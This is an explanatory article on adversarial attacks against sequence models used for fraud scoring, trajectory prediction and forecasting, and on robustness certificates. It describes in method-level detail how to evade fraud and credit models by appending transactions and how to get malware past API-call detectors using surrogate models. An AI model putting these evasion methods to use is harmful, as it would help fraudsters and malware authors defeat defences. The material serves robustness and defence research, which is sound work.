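# Adversarial attacks on sequence models in fraud detection, trajectory prediction and forecasting, and what they mean for certified models

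## Sequence models, small input changes and robustness certificates

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes an ordered list of events or measurements as input. Banks use sequence models to score card payments for fraud, and researchers on automated driving use them to predict where pedestrians and vehicles will move. Grid operators use them to forecast loads, traffic planners to forecast speeds, and traders to forecast prices.

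An adversarial attack is a small, deliberately chosen change to a model's input that makes the output wrong. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers demonstrated such changes on spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks that classify images in 2013. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to models that process sequences. Separate research aims to produce robustness certificates, which are proofs that no change to a given input within stated limits can alter the output.

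### How a sequence model turns a history into an output

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time. Between steps it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which serves as its memory of everything so far. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old hidden state and the current input, and from nothing else. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give the traditional rule, which with one common choice of function is:

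hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the hidden state after that step. W and U are tables of weights learned in training, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network applies the same W and U at every step, so it can process a history of any length.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number that starts at 0, with W = 1 and U = 0.5, and the inputs are 1, 0, 0. The hidden state is then 0.76 after the first step, 0.36 after the second and 0.18 after the third. The first input still affects the third state, but its influence shrinks at every step. A related problem occurs in training, where the error signal used to adjust the weights travels backwards through the same steps and, as Chung and colleagues explain, usually fades on the way.

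Two common forms of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), address this with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, by which the network multiplies some other quantity. The LSTM adds a separate memory cell c with the rule cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ c̃ₜ. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate i sets how much of the new content c̃ enters, and an output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. The GRU does without the separate cell:

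hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

If a GRU's update gate z is 0.1, the new state is nine tenths old state and one tenth candidate state h̃. A reset gate controls how much of the old state enters that candidate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents the GRU as a streamlined LSTM that is faster to compute. Both add new content to the retained part of the old state, whereas a plain recurrent network overwrites its state at each step. A gated network can therefore preserve a distant event almost intact, including one that an attacker inserted.

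*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which processes the whole sequence together and has no hidden state that passes from step to step. For each position, it compares a vector called the query with vectors called keys, one for every position in the sequence. Better matches get larger weights, and the output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Information can therefore pass from step 1 to step 500 in one operation, whereas a recurrent network needs 499 updates. A weighted sum ignores order, so Vaswani and colleagues add an encoding of each position to its input. When the model must predict what comes next, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones.

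Payment companies have built on both designs. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer for Visa's payment network and notes that earlier transaction models often relied on GRUs. *CADENCE* (2026) lists Visa, Nubank and Featurespace among the companies that have trained models on long sequences of consumer transactions.

### Three tasks and the cost of error

**Scoring a customer's transactions.** The model takes the transaction history of one card or customer and outputs a risk score. An example table from Yeh and colleagues lists four payments on one card within about eight minutes: $13.24 at merchant C, $101.57 at merchant A, $15.12 at merchant C again and $1.26 at merchant B. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (Branco, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) describes a GRU-based system from Feedzai that takes in the amount, merchant, time and other fields of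 each payment and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system approves or blocks the payment depending on whether the score is above a threshold. History matters because a $10,000 payment is unremarkable on a card often used for payments of that size but suspicious on one that never has been. The system stores one hidden state per card, loads it when the card's next payment arrives, and saves the updated version.

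Both missed frauds and false alarms cost money. If the model misses a fraud, the bank or merchant has to reimburse the cardholder; if it raises a false alarm, an honest customer's card is declined. Companies limit false alarms by capping how often they intervene. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ant International's payment platform works with an intervention budget of 0.5% of transactions. On a simple reading, only the 500 highest-scoring payments out of 100,000 draw an intervention, so a fraudster only needs to push a payment below 500th place. Lenders use the same kind of transaction history to predict whether a customer will default. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), which describes Nubank's model, states that errors in these predictions lead to financial losses and misallocated credit.

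Trajectory prediction models use past positions to predict future ones. Much of the work on pedestrians uses ETH and UCY, two public datasets of recorded walking paths, and follows a standard protocol described in *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025). The model receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Each position is a pair of coordinates in metres, so the model takes 16 numbers as input and outputs 24. A car that relies on a wrong prediction may brake for a pedestrian who stays on the kerb, or fail to brake for one who steps into the road.

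A model that forecasts a measured quantity takes a run of past readings and predicts future ones, usually of the same quantity. In a small audio example from Chung and colleagues, a network takes 20 consecutive samples of a sound signal and predicts the next 10. A load forecaster might take a week of hourly electricity demand and predict the next day's. The consequences of an error depend on who acts on the forecast. If a demand forecast is too low, a grid operator may have too little generation ready, and a trader with a wrong price forecast buys or sells at a loss.

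Fraud detection assigns inputs to categories, which NIST calls classification. Trajectory prediction and forecasting are regression tasks because they predict continuous numbers. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a forecast always has some error, so researchers have to choose how large the error must be for an attack on a forecaster to count as a success.

### Two ways to measure performance

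ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks frauds above honest payments. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of frauds caught against the share of honest payments wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. Suppose two frauds score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest payments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraud scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If an attacker lowers the first fraud's score from 0.9 to 0.2, the fraud scores higher in only three pairs, and the ROC AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance level.

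The measure covers the whole ranking, but a bank that can act on only 0.5% of transactions uses just the top. Han and colleagues therefore also measure the share of risky transactions that score in the top 0.5%.

*Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Dynamics-based Deep Learning* (2023) defines the average displacement error (ADE) as the mean straight-line distance between predicted and true positions, taken over all pedestrians and all predicted steps. If the predictions for one pedestrian miss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 metres over three steps, the ADE is 0.3 metres. The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last step, so in this example it is 0.6 metres.

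Many models predict several possible paths, and published ADE figures often score only the path closest to the truth, as in *Social Interpretable Tree for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2022). On the road, that path cannot be identified in advance, so these figures overstate the model's accuracy for anyone who has to act on its predictions.

### Small changes and the attacker behind them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. For a classifier f and an input x, Papernot and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change z for which f(x + z) differs from f(x). In their version for models that output sequences, the attacker chooses a desired output and looks for the smallest change that brings the model's output within a set distance of it. Exact solutions are often infeasible to compute, so practical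 attack algorithms find approximate ones.

Calling a change "smallest" requires a measure of size. If an attacker shifts one reading by 3 units and another by 4, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L-infinity norm is the largest single shift, 4.

The choice of norm greatly affects which changes to a sequence are allowed. For example, if a pedestrian's observed path has 16 coordinates, shifting every coordinate by 0.1 metres (an all-step perturbation) has an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.4. If only one coordinate of one position shifts by 0.4 metres (a one-step perturbation), both norms are 0.4. An L2 limit of 0.4 therefore allows both changes, but an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows only the first.

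The perturbation set contains every change the attacker is assumed to be able to make. Most theoretical work uses a ball, which contains every change whose norm is below some radius ε. The radius is hard to interpret without its units. Branco and colleagues, for instance, rescale payment amounts by their standard deviation before the network receives them, so if that deviation were $80, a radius of 0.1 would allow a shift of $8. A ball also fits some inputs badly. Merchant categories such as grocer and petrol station have no obvious distance between them, and an attacker who can add a payment changes the length of the sequence. Counting the steps changed, a measure Papernot and colleagues mention, suits these cases better. NIST adds that in fields such as network security, attacks designed for images tend to produce inputs that could not occur in practice.

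The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as what they can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study white-box attacks because they test the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. The output may be a score or only a decision, as when a customer at a till sees whether the payment went through. There are also intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

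An attacker without white-box access to a model can train a surrogate to stand in for it, run a white-box attack on the surrogate, and then try the resulting inputs on the real model. The attack transfers, meaning it also works on the real model, to the extent that the two models make similar mistakes. How well it transfers has to be tested in each case.

All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by inserting false examples into the training data. A fraudster who makes a few harmless purchases today to lower tomorrow's risk score changes the hidden state that a sequence model stores for the card, but not the model's weights, so this is evasion. If the bank later retrains the model on those purchases, the same act could also become poisoning.

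### What a certificate states

A certificate is a statement that one property of a model's output holds for every changed version of one input within a given perturbation set. Suppose a model gives a fraudulent payment a score of 0.80, and the bank blocks anything above 0.50. The certified property might be that the score stays above 0.50 when an attacker changes each of the last ten amounts by at most $5. The certificate would not cover a $6 change to one amount, an inserted eleventh payment, or another customer's history. For a model that forecasts electricity load, the property could be that the prediction stays within 50 megawatts of the original forecast.

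For classifiers, *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, expresses the task as minimising a margin over the perturbation set. The margin is the model's confidence in the correct class minus its confidence in a rival class. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, no allowed change can alter the decision. The largest radius for which this holds at a given input is the certified radius.

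Because the proof covers every change in the set, a valid certificate holds against both white-box and black-box attackers. But a certified model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that scores every payment at 0 would have a perfect certificate for every customer and catch no fraud.

Testing a model with attacks gives weaker information than a certificate does. If a search finds no harmful change, there may be none, or the search may have been poor. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against relatively weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. A successful attack, however, proves that a harmful change exists.

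An attack thus gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack flips a decision with a change of size 0.30, and a certificate rules out harmful changes up to 0.10, the smallest harmful change is larger than 0.10 and at most 0.30. If a further search at size 0.20 finds no harmful change, that is some evidence that the smallest one is larger than 0.20, but not proof.

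A model that fails certification may still be robust. Li and colleagues call a method complete if "not verified" always means that a harmful change exists. Complete methods need too much computation to scale to networks of common size. Most practical methods are incomplete. They compute a lower limit on the margin, and when that limit falls below zero, the model may be vulnerable or the limit may be too loose. One family of methods, bound propagation, tracks limits on every value inside the network. Another, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input, and its certificates usually have a small stated probability of being wrong, such as 0.1%.

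Researchers usually report the share of test inputs on which a classifier is both correct and certified. If that share is 620 of 1,000, the classifier's accuracy on the 1,000 inputs is at least 62% under any attack within the certified set of changes, leaving aside the small error probability of randomized methods. This figure covers only the test inputs, so a new customer's history needs its own certificate.

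## How a small change spreads through a recurrent network

In a recurrent network, a past input can affect the output only through the hidden states that follow it. To find which past inputs are worth changing, an attacker has to calculate how much of a change survives each update of the hidden state.

### The gradient with respect to an early input

Unrolling a network over time means writing out a separate copy of the update rule for every step, which turns the loop into a chain of n ordinary calculations. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect of input xₖ on the output y is then a product:

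∂y/∂xₖ = (∂y/∂hₙ) × (∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁) × … × (∂hₖ₊₁/∂hₖ) × (∂hₖ/∂xₖ)

Each factor ∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁ is the rate at which one hidden state changes with the state before it. When the hidden state is a list of numbers, the factor is a table of such rates, called a Jacobian matrix. When the state is a single number and hⱼ = tanh(W xⱼ + U hⱼ₋₁), the factor is U(1 − hⱼ²).

In the earlier example with W = 1, U = 0.5 and inputs 1, 0, 0, the hidden states were 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. The derivative of the third state with respect to the first input is 0.42 × 0.43 × 0.48, or about 0.09. Raising the first input by 0.1 should raise the third state by about 0.009. The actual increase is 0.008, because a gradient is accurate only for very small changes. Raising the third input by 0.1 raises the third state by 0.095, more than ten times as much.

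Backpropagation through time, the procedure used to train recurrent networks, computes the same kind of product. Papernot and colleagues used it to attack these networks by holding the weights fixed and taking derivatives with respect to the inputs. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every number in the input history.

### When early changes fade and when they persist

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) worked out when this product shrinks in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Suppose the weights U can lengthen a vector by at most a factor s, and the slope of the activation function is at most γ (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid). Each step then multiplies a change to the hidden state by at most sγ. If sγ is 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the change is left after 50 steps. A change can grow exponentially only if sγ is above 1, and even then it may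 not.

The rate at which a change grows or shrinks depends on the input data as well as the weights, as *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) points out. For example, if a large input pushes a tanh unit to 0.99, its slope is only 0.02, so almost none of an earlier change passes through it. An attacker therefore needs a new gradient for each input history.

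A small early change can also have a large effect later. Pascanu and colleagues discuss a single unit with a recurrent weight of 5 that can settle at either of two values for some settings of its bias. If the state is near the boundary between them, a tiny change can push it across, and the state then drifts to the other value unless later inputs push it back.

Along the direct path through an LSTM's memory cell, a change to the cell is multiplied by the forget gate's value at each step. If that value stays at 0.99, about 61% of the change remains after 50 steps, compared with 0.5% at 0.9. Shrinking the recurrent weights makes the effect of earlier tampering fade, but Pascanu and colleagues note that it also makes long-term memory impossible.

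### One-step and all-step changes in a 20-step example

Consider a network without tanh, hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, whose output is the hidden state after 20 steps. A shift of 0.05 in the last input moves the output by 0.05. The same shift in the first input passes through 19 updates and moves it by 0.05 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.007. If the attacker shifts every input by 0.05, the effects add up:

0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) = 0.05 × 8.78 ≈ 0.44

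The table shows how the result changes with the recurrent factor.

| Recurrent factor | Output moves by, if only step 1 shifts | If only step 20 shifts | If all 20 steps shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 2.86 |

Whether an attacker should change one step or all of them depends on what the perturbation set limits. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the best small change under each norm. If the set limits the largest single shift (the L-infinity norm), the attacker should move every input by the full amount in its harmful direction. If it limits the total of all shifts (the L1 norm), the attacker should put the whole shift into the input with the largest derivative. In the 20-step example with a factor of 0.9, a total shift of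 1.0 moves the output by 0.44 when the attacker spreads it evenly, and by 1.0 when it all goes into the last step.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same addition to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable. If a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε can move the output by εmn, so imperceptible changes to many inputs can have a large combined effect. A fading recurrence limits this growth. If it multiplies its previous state by 0.9 at each step, shifts of 0.05 can never move the output by more than 0.5, however long the history.

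Random noise changes the output much less because its effects largely cancel. If each of the 20 shifts is +0.05 or −0.05 at random, the output typically moves by about 0.11 instead of 0.44.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and that some, including LSTMs, are deliberately designed to behave this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the strict version of this claim, reporting more non-linearity in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The sum above is exact for a linear recurrence, but for a real network it is only a first estimate.

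### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the L-infinity solution directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so each input value with a nonzero derivative moves by exactly ε.

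For classification, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, L = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a fraud model gives a fraudulent payment a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22; at 0.2 it is 1.61. For regression, a common choice is the mean squared error between the m predicted values ŷᵢ and the true values yᵢ:

L = (1/m) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

An attacker who wants a particular wrong forecast can replace the true values in the loss function with that forecast, then change the input in the direction that lowers the loss.

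FGSM takes a single step and assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that returns any input outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, three updates in the same direction would shift a reading by 0.06, and the projection reduces this to 0.05. To perturb a single time step, the attacker allows changes only at that time step, and repeats the attack for each time step in turn. The attacker can use the same restriction to leave unchanged any records they cannot alter.

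PGD usually starts from a random point in the set. This matters especially for forecasts, because the attacker often does not know the true future values and may use the model's own unaltered forecast in their place. The error and its gradient are then exactly zero at the original input, so FGSM has no direction to follow.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found very similar final losses. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would rarely do much better, though they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. Because their experiments used image classifiers, the results give only indirect support for relying on PGD to test recurrent networks.

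### Discrete events

Gradient steps work on amounts, positions and readings, but an attacker cannot add 0.01 to a word or a merchant code. Models turn each such item, called a token, into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The gradient with respect to the embedding exists, but an embedding shifted along it will almost never match that of a real token.

An attacker can use one of two methods. The first uses the gradient as a guide and picks the valid token whose embedding lies closest to the indicated direction. Because the replacement may be far from the original, the gradient can be a poor guide to its effect, so the attacker has to run the model again to check. The second is to search by trying substitutions or insertions, checking the model's output, and keeping the changes that help. Search needs no gradients, so black-box attackers can use it too.

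*Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack of this kind on detectors that read a program's API calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or contact a server. The attack succeeded about 98% of the time when the attacker could see the detector's confidence score and 88% when only the decision was visible.

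The changed sequence must also still serve the attacker's purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, criticises an earlier attack by Hu and Tan because it might insert a call that ends the program halfway through. The malware would then evade the detector but do no harm. Attacks on bank transactions face a similar constraint, since every inserted payment must be one a customer could make.

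### The first attacks on recurrent networks

Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on two recurrent networks, both with white-box access.

The first was an LSTM that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its dictionary held 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack picked a word in the review, replaced it with the dictionary word that best matched the direction of the gradient, and repeated this until the label flipped. It succeeded on all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words per review, or about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. In one case, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" was enough.

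The result shows that gradients can guide word changes in a recurrent network, but the 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Papernot and colleagues attacked the reviews that the model had trained on, where its accuracy was 100%; on new reviews it was 78.21%. A reader would also notice many of the changes, and they list better grammar as future work. This LSTM averages its hidden states over all steps before it classifies, so an early word can affect the output directly, even if its effect does not last until the final state.

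The other network was a plain recurrent network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. The researchers trained it on 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five input values and three output values per step. Each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change a chosen output, they looked for input values with respect to which that output had a large derivative and the other outputs had small ones. In their example, large changes to two of the 50 input values, at steps 4 and 6, altered one output value at step 5 and another at step 8. The example illustrates the method, but they give no success rate for this task.

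### Program calls and attackers who know the defence

*Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) studies malware detectors that read API calls in windows of 140, with 314 possible types of call. The attack only inserts calls, because removing one could break the malware. It chooses a random position, inserts the call that best matches the gradient, and repeats, up to 93 times per window. Against an undefended LSTM, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with white-box access and 99.99% with a surrogate model. Inserting random calls succeeded 22.97% of the time.

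According to the paper's abstract, defences cut the attack's effectiveness from 99.9% to 15%, but the 15% applies to an attacker who does not know about the defence. Rosenberg and colleagues also tested white-box attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it, and the defences did much worse against them. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded, calculated from the paper's detection rates.

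| Defence | Surrogate attack | White-box attack, unaware of the defence | White-box attack, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 51% | 13% | 61% |
| Ensemble trained on subsequences | 43% | 14% | 77% |
| Adversarial signatures | 25% | 25% | 88% |
| Adversarial training | 88% | 52% | 89% |

Sequence squeezing, the paper's main proposal, groups calls with similar functions and replaces each with one representative of its group, which cuts the vocabulary from 314 calls to 157. The detector scores both the original and the squeezed sequence and raises an alarm if the scores differ by more than 0.18. The adapted attacker inserts only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged, and keeps trying until the two scores are close. Rosenberg and colleagues stopped this attack after ten rounds, so an attacker who ran more rounds might succeed more than 61% of the time.

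The 15% figure also matches only the white-box results. Against the surrogate attack, which the paper calls the realistic one, the best defence still let through a quarter of attacks. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an imperfect defence is better than none, because an attacker with a single piece of malware must spend time reworking it. They accept that this argument fails against an attacker who has many pieces of malware and needs only one to get through.

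### Why attacks transfer from a surrogate

When an attacker computes a change on a surrogate, its effect on the target depends on how similar the two gradients are. For a small change of L2 size ε, Demontis and colleagues show that the target's loss rises by approximately:

ε × (size of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients of the surrogate and the target. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the surrogate attack does as much damage as a white-box attack. If they are at right angles, it does none.

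Suppose the target is the 20-step recurrence with a factor of 0.9 and the attacker's surrogate has a factor of 0.5. The surrogate puts too little weight on older inputs, so cos θ is about 0.69 and an L2 attack achieves about 69% of the white-box effect. An L-infinity attack achieves the full effect because it uses only the signs of the derivatives, which are all positive in both models. The one-step attack also transfers fully, since both models respond most to the last input.

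The surrogate also has to give stable directions for changing the input. A complex model's loss can change sharply when its training data change, and an attack built on it may exploit a quirk that the target does not share. In tests on handwritten digits, where the attacks did not query the target, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates worked better on average, even when trained on only 20% of the available surrogate data. Larger changes to the input also make an attack more likely to succeed, because the smallest change that fools the surrogate may not quite fool the target. Targets with smaller gradients were harder to attack, but this comparison holds only between models of the same type.

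None of these experiments included a recurrent network. Rosenberg and colleagues provide evidence for recurrent networks, using a surrogate GRU built from only 70 samples to guide attacks on an LSTM with a different size and training method. But their attack also queried the LSTM as it ran, and kept inserting calls until the LSTM classified the window as harmless. The 99.99% success rate therefore reflects both the surrogate and the repeated queries, and an attacker with only one attempt should expect a lower rate.

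## Attacks on models that read bank transactions

A bank customer trying to mislead the bank's model has far fewer options than an attacker rewriting malware. The customer cannot change past payments and can usually only add new ones, each of which costs money. The customer also cannot see the model's weights or test thousands of versions of a transaction history to find one that works. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) designed the attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* with these limits in mind, and several later studies build on their work.

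### Four datasets and two ways to choose a payment

Fursov and colleagues used four datasets of customer records from three financial institutions. Each transaction has an amount, a time and a merchant category code, which labels the type of business, such as a drugstore or a cash machine. On two datasets, the model predicted which of four age bands a customer belonged to. On the third it predicted whether the customer would leave the bank (churn), and on the fourth whether the customer would default on consumer credit.

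None of the labels marked fraud. The researchers suggest that banks can use the results to improve fraud detection, but this is an argument by analogy. Fraud labels are usually much rarer and often apply to a single payment, whereas the age and churn labels describe a customer.

For each dataset, the researchers trained the target model on 65% of the data and a surrogate on the other 35%. The black-box attacks never queried the target, but they assumed the attacker had unusually good data for training the surrogate. On the first age dataset, 35% of the data covers about 10,500 customers of the same institution, all with known ages, and few outsiders could obtain such records.

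Some of the attacks replaced transactions anywhere in the history, while others only added new ones at the end. The researchers chose the new merchant codes either by gradient, much as Papernot and colleagues chose replacement words, or by sampling. For the sampling attacks, they drew plausible codes from a language model trained on transaction histories and kept the version that worked best against the surrogate.

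### How many predictions changed

The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same after an attack, with GRUs as both surrogate and target. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Accuracy before the attack | Two sampled transactions appended, black-box | Four appended by gradient, black-box | Four appended by gradient, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 56% | 45% | 47% | 0% |
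| Age, second dataset | 66% | 12% | 19% | 5% |
| Churn | 67% | 55% | 46% | 35% |
| Credit default | 86% | – | 44% (six appended) | 14% (six appended) |

Two appended transactions left 12% of predictions unchanged on the second age dataset and 55% on churn. On credit default, six appended transactions left 44% unchanged in the black-box test and 14% in the white-box test. Knowing the target model's weights made a large difference on the first age dataset and on credit default, and a smaller one on churn.

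Fursov and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy", the measure behind these figures, in two different ways. In their text, it is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly after the attack, but their formula counts predictions that stay the same, whether right or wrong. On the first age dataset, an attack that did nothing would score 56% by the first definition and 100% by the second. A result of 49% could therefore mean a loss of seven points of accuracy or a change in about half of all predictions. The table above follows the formula because it matches nearly all the numbers they report for success per changed transaction.

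By this measure, an attack succeeds if it changes the prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. Before any attack, the model put 44% of customers in the first age dataset in the wrong band. Moving one of these customers to any other band counts as a success, even if the new band is the right one.

The researchers also state that they can fool a model with a probability of "at least 0.8" after no more than two changes on average. Eight of their black-box results with GRUs as both surrogate and target involve two or fewer changes, and the success rates run from 38% to 88%. Only the 88%, from the second age dataset, reaches 0.8, and it is doubtful because the reported success per changed transaction is 0.39, which implies a success rate of about 78% for two transactions. Six more black-box results with two or fewer changes come from tests where the surrogate and target were different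 types of network. Their success rates run from 18% to 91%, and only the 91% reaches 0.8. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a 2026 survey, repeats the stronger reading. It uses this study as its example of attacks on transaction records and describes such models as highly sensitive even when very few records change.

On the first age dataset, the black-box attacks changed about half of the predictions, but the model's confidence in its original answer fell by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average. This suggests that many predictions were close to a tie. If a model gives one age band a probability of 0.31 and another 0.28, almost any new payment might reverse their order. The results do not include a comparison with randomly chosen payments, which would have shown how often such reversals happen. In the white-box tests on the same dataset, confidence fell by 0.23 to 0.48, which is more than it takes to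 reverse a near-tie.

On the churn data, Fursov and colleagues found that longer transaction sequences were harder to attack, and that more transactions had to be added to them before the prediction changed. A new customer's record may therefore be easier to manipulate than a long-standing customer's.

### Surrogates of a different type

An attacker may not know what kind of network a bank uses, so Fursov and colleagues also tried surrogates of a different type from the target. These included convolutional networks (CNNs), which look for short patterns of neighbouring transactions anywhere in the history. The next table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after the appended gradient attack, which added six transactions for default prediction and four for the other tasks.

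| Dataset | GRU surrogate, GRU target | CNN surrogate, LSTM target | GRU surrogate, CNN target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 47% | 30% | 2% |
| Age, second dataset | 19% | 80% | – |
| Churn | 46% | 43% | 53% |
| Credit default | 44% | 64% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that attacks are much less effective when the surrogate and target differ in type. Results on two datasets clearly support this: the unchanged share rose from 19% to 80% on the second age dataset and from 44% to 64% on the default dataset. On the churn dataset there was little difference. On the first age dataset the attack worked better across types, and an attack using a GRU surrogate was almost as effective against the CNN as a white-box attack was against the GRU.

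The differences may arise partly because some targets' predictions are easier to change than others'. No two columns of the table share a target, so the results cannot separate this from the effect of a mismatched surrogate. Either way, a bank should not assume that an unusual architecture will protect it.

### Amounts, detectors and retraining

The cost of an attack that required large payments would deter most people. To test whether the amount matters, Fursov and colleagues appended a single transaction to histories in the first age dataset and varied the limit on its amount from 300 to 100,000 currency units. The attack left 9% of predictions unchanged at the lowest limit and 4% at the highest. The worst result for the attacker was 20%, at a limit of 1,000. The researchers infer that the model takes most of its information from the merchant code. They do not say whether the test was black-box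 or white-box. It was probably white-box, because appending four transactions in the black-box test on the same data left 47% of predictions unchanged. The small effect of the amount may therefore not hold for an attacker without access to the model's internals.

The researchers also trained a separate GRU to tell attacked histories from real ones. Half of its test cases were attacked, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

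| Attack | Detector accuracy across the four datasets |
|---|---|
| Appended, chosen by gradient | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Appended, chosen by sampling | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Replaced, chosen by gradient | 0.49 to 0.95 |
| Replaced, chosen by sampling | 0.42 to 0.66 |

The appended gradient attack is easy to spot partly because it keeps using the same few merchant codes, about 15 of the 187 (8%) on the first age dataset. The sampling attack that replaces transactions is much harder to detect, but it was weak on the default dataset, where it left 78% of predictions unchanged in the black-box test. It also rewrites payments that have already happened, which a customer cannot do, so the attacks open to an ordinary customer are the ones the detector caught.

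Even with those accuracies, a detector could raise mostly false alarms in daily use if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 histories contain an attack, and a detector is right 99% of the time on both attacked and honest histories. It would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest customers. The researchers also trained their detector on examples of the attacks used in the test, and they did not try an attacker who knew about the detector and worked around it. In the malware experiments by Rosenberg and colleagues, defences were much less effective against such attackers.

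Adversarial training gave a similar result. On the second age dataset, each attack was tested against a model trained with about 15,000 additional histories that had been altered by that same attack and correctly labeled. The models were robust to most of the attacks, but the sampling attack that replaces transactions still worked to some extent.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

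*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which outside teams attacked and defended models of credit default. The organisers trained a GRU on 300 transactions from each of 50,000 bank customers. About 4% of customers in the data had defaulted. The model's ROC AUC was about 0.70, which the organisers describe as typical for this task.

In the attack track, participants could change at most ten of a customer's 300 transactions, and each new amount had to fall within the range seen for its merchant code. A simple baseline attack copied the last ten transactions of a customer with an extreme score into the histories of customers from the opposite class. Under this attack, the ROC AUC was about 0.69.

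The 58 participants had full access to the model and made 649 submissions, the best of which lowered the ROC AUC from about 0.69 to about 0.25, well below chance. The organisers estimate that an attacker could compromise a leaked model within about two weeks. Random changes had almost no effect. In a later test on the same kind of GRU, ten of them lowered the ROC AUC only from 0.704 to 0.701.

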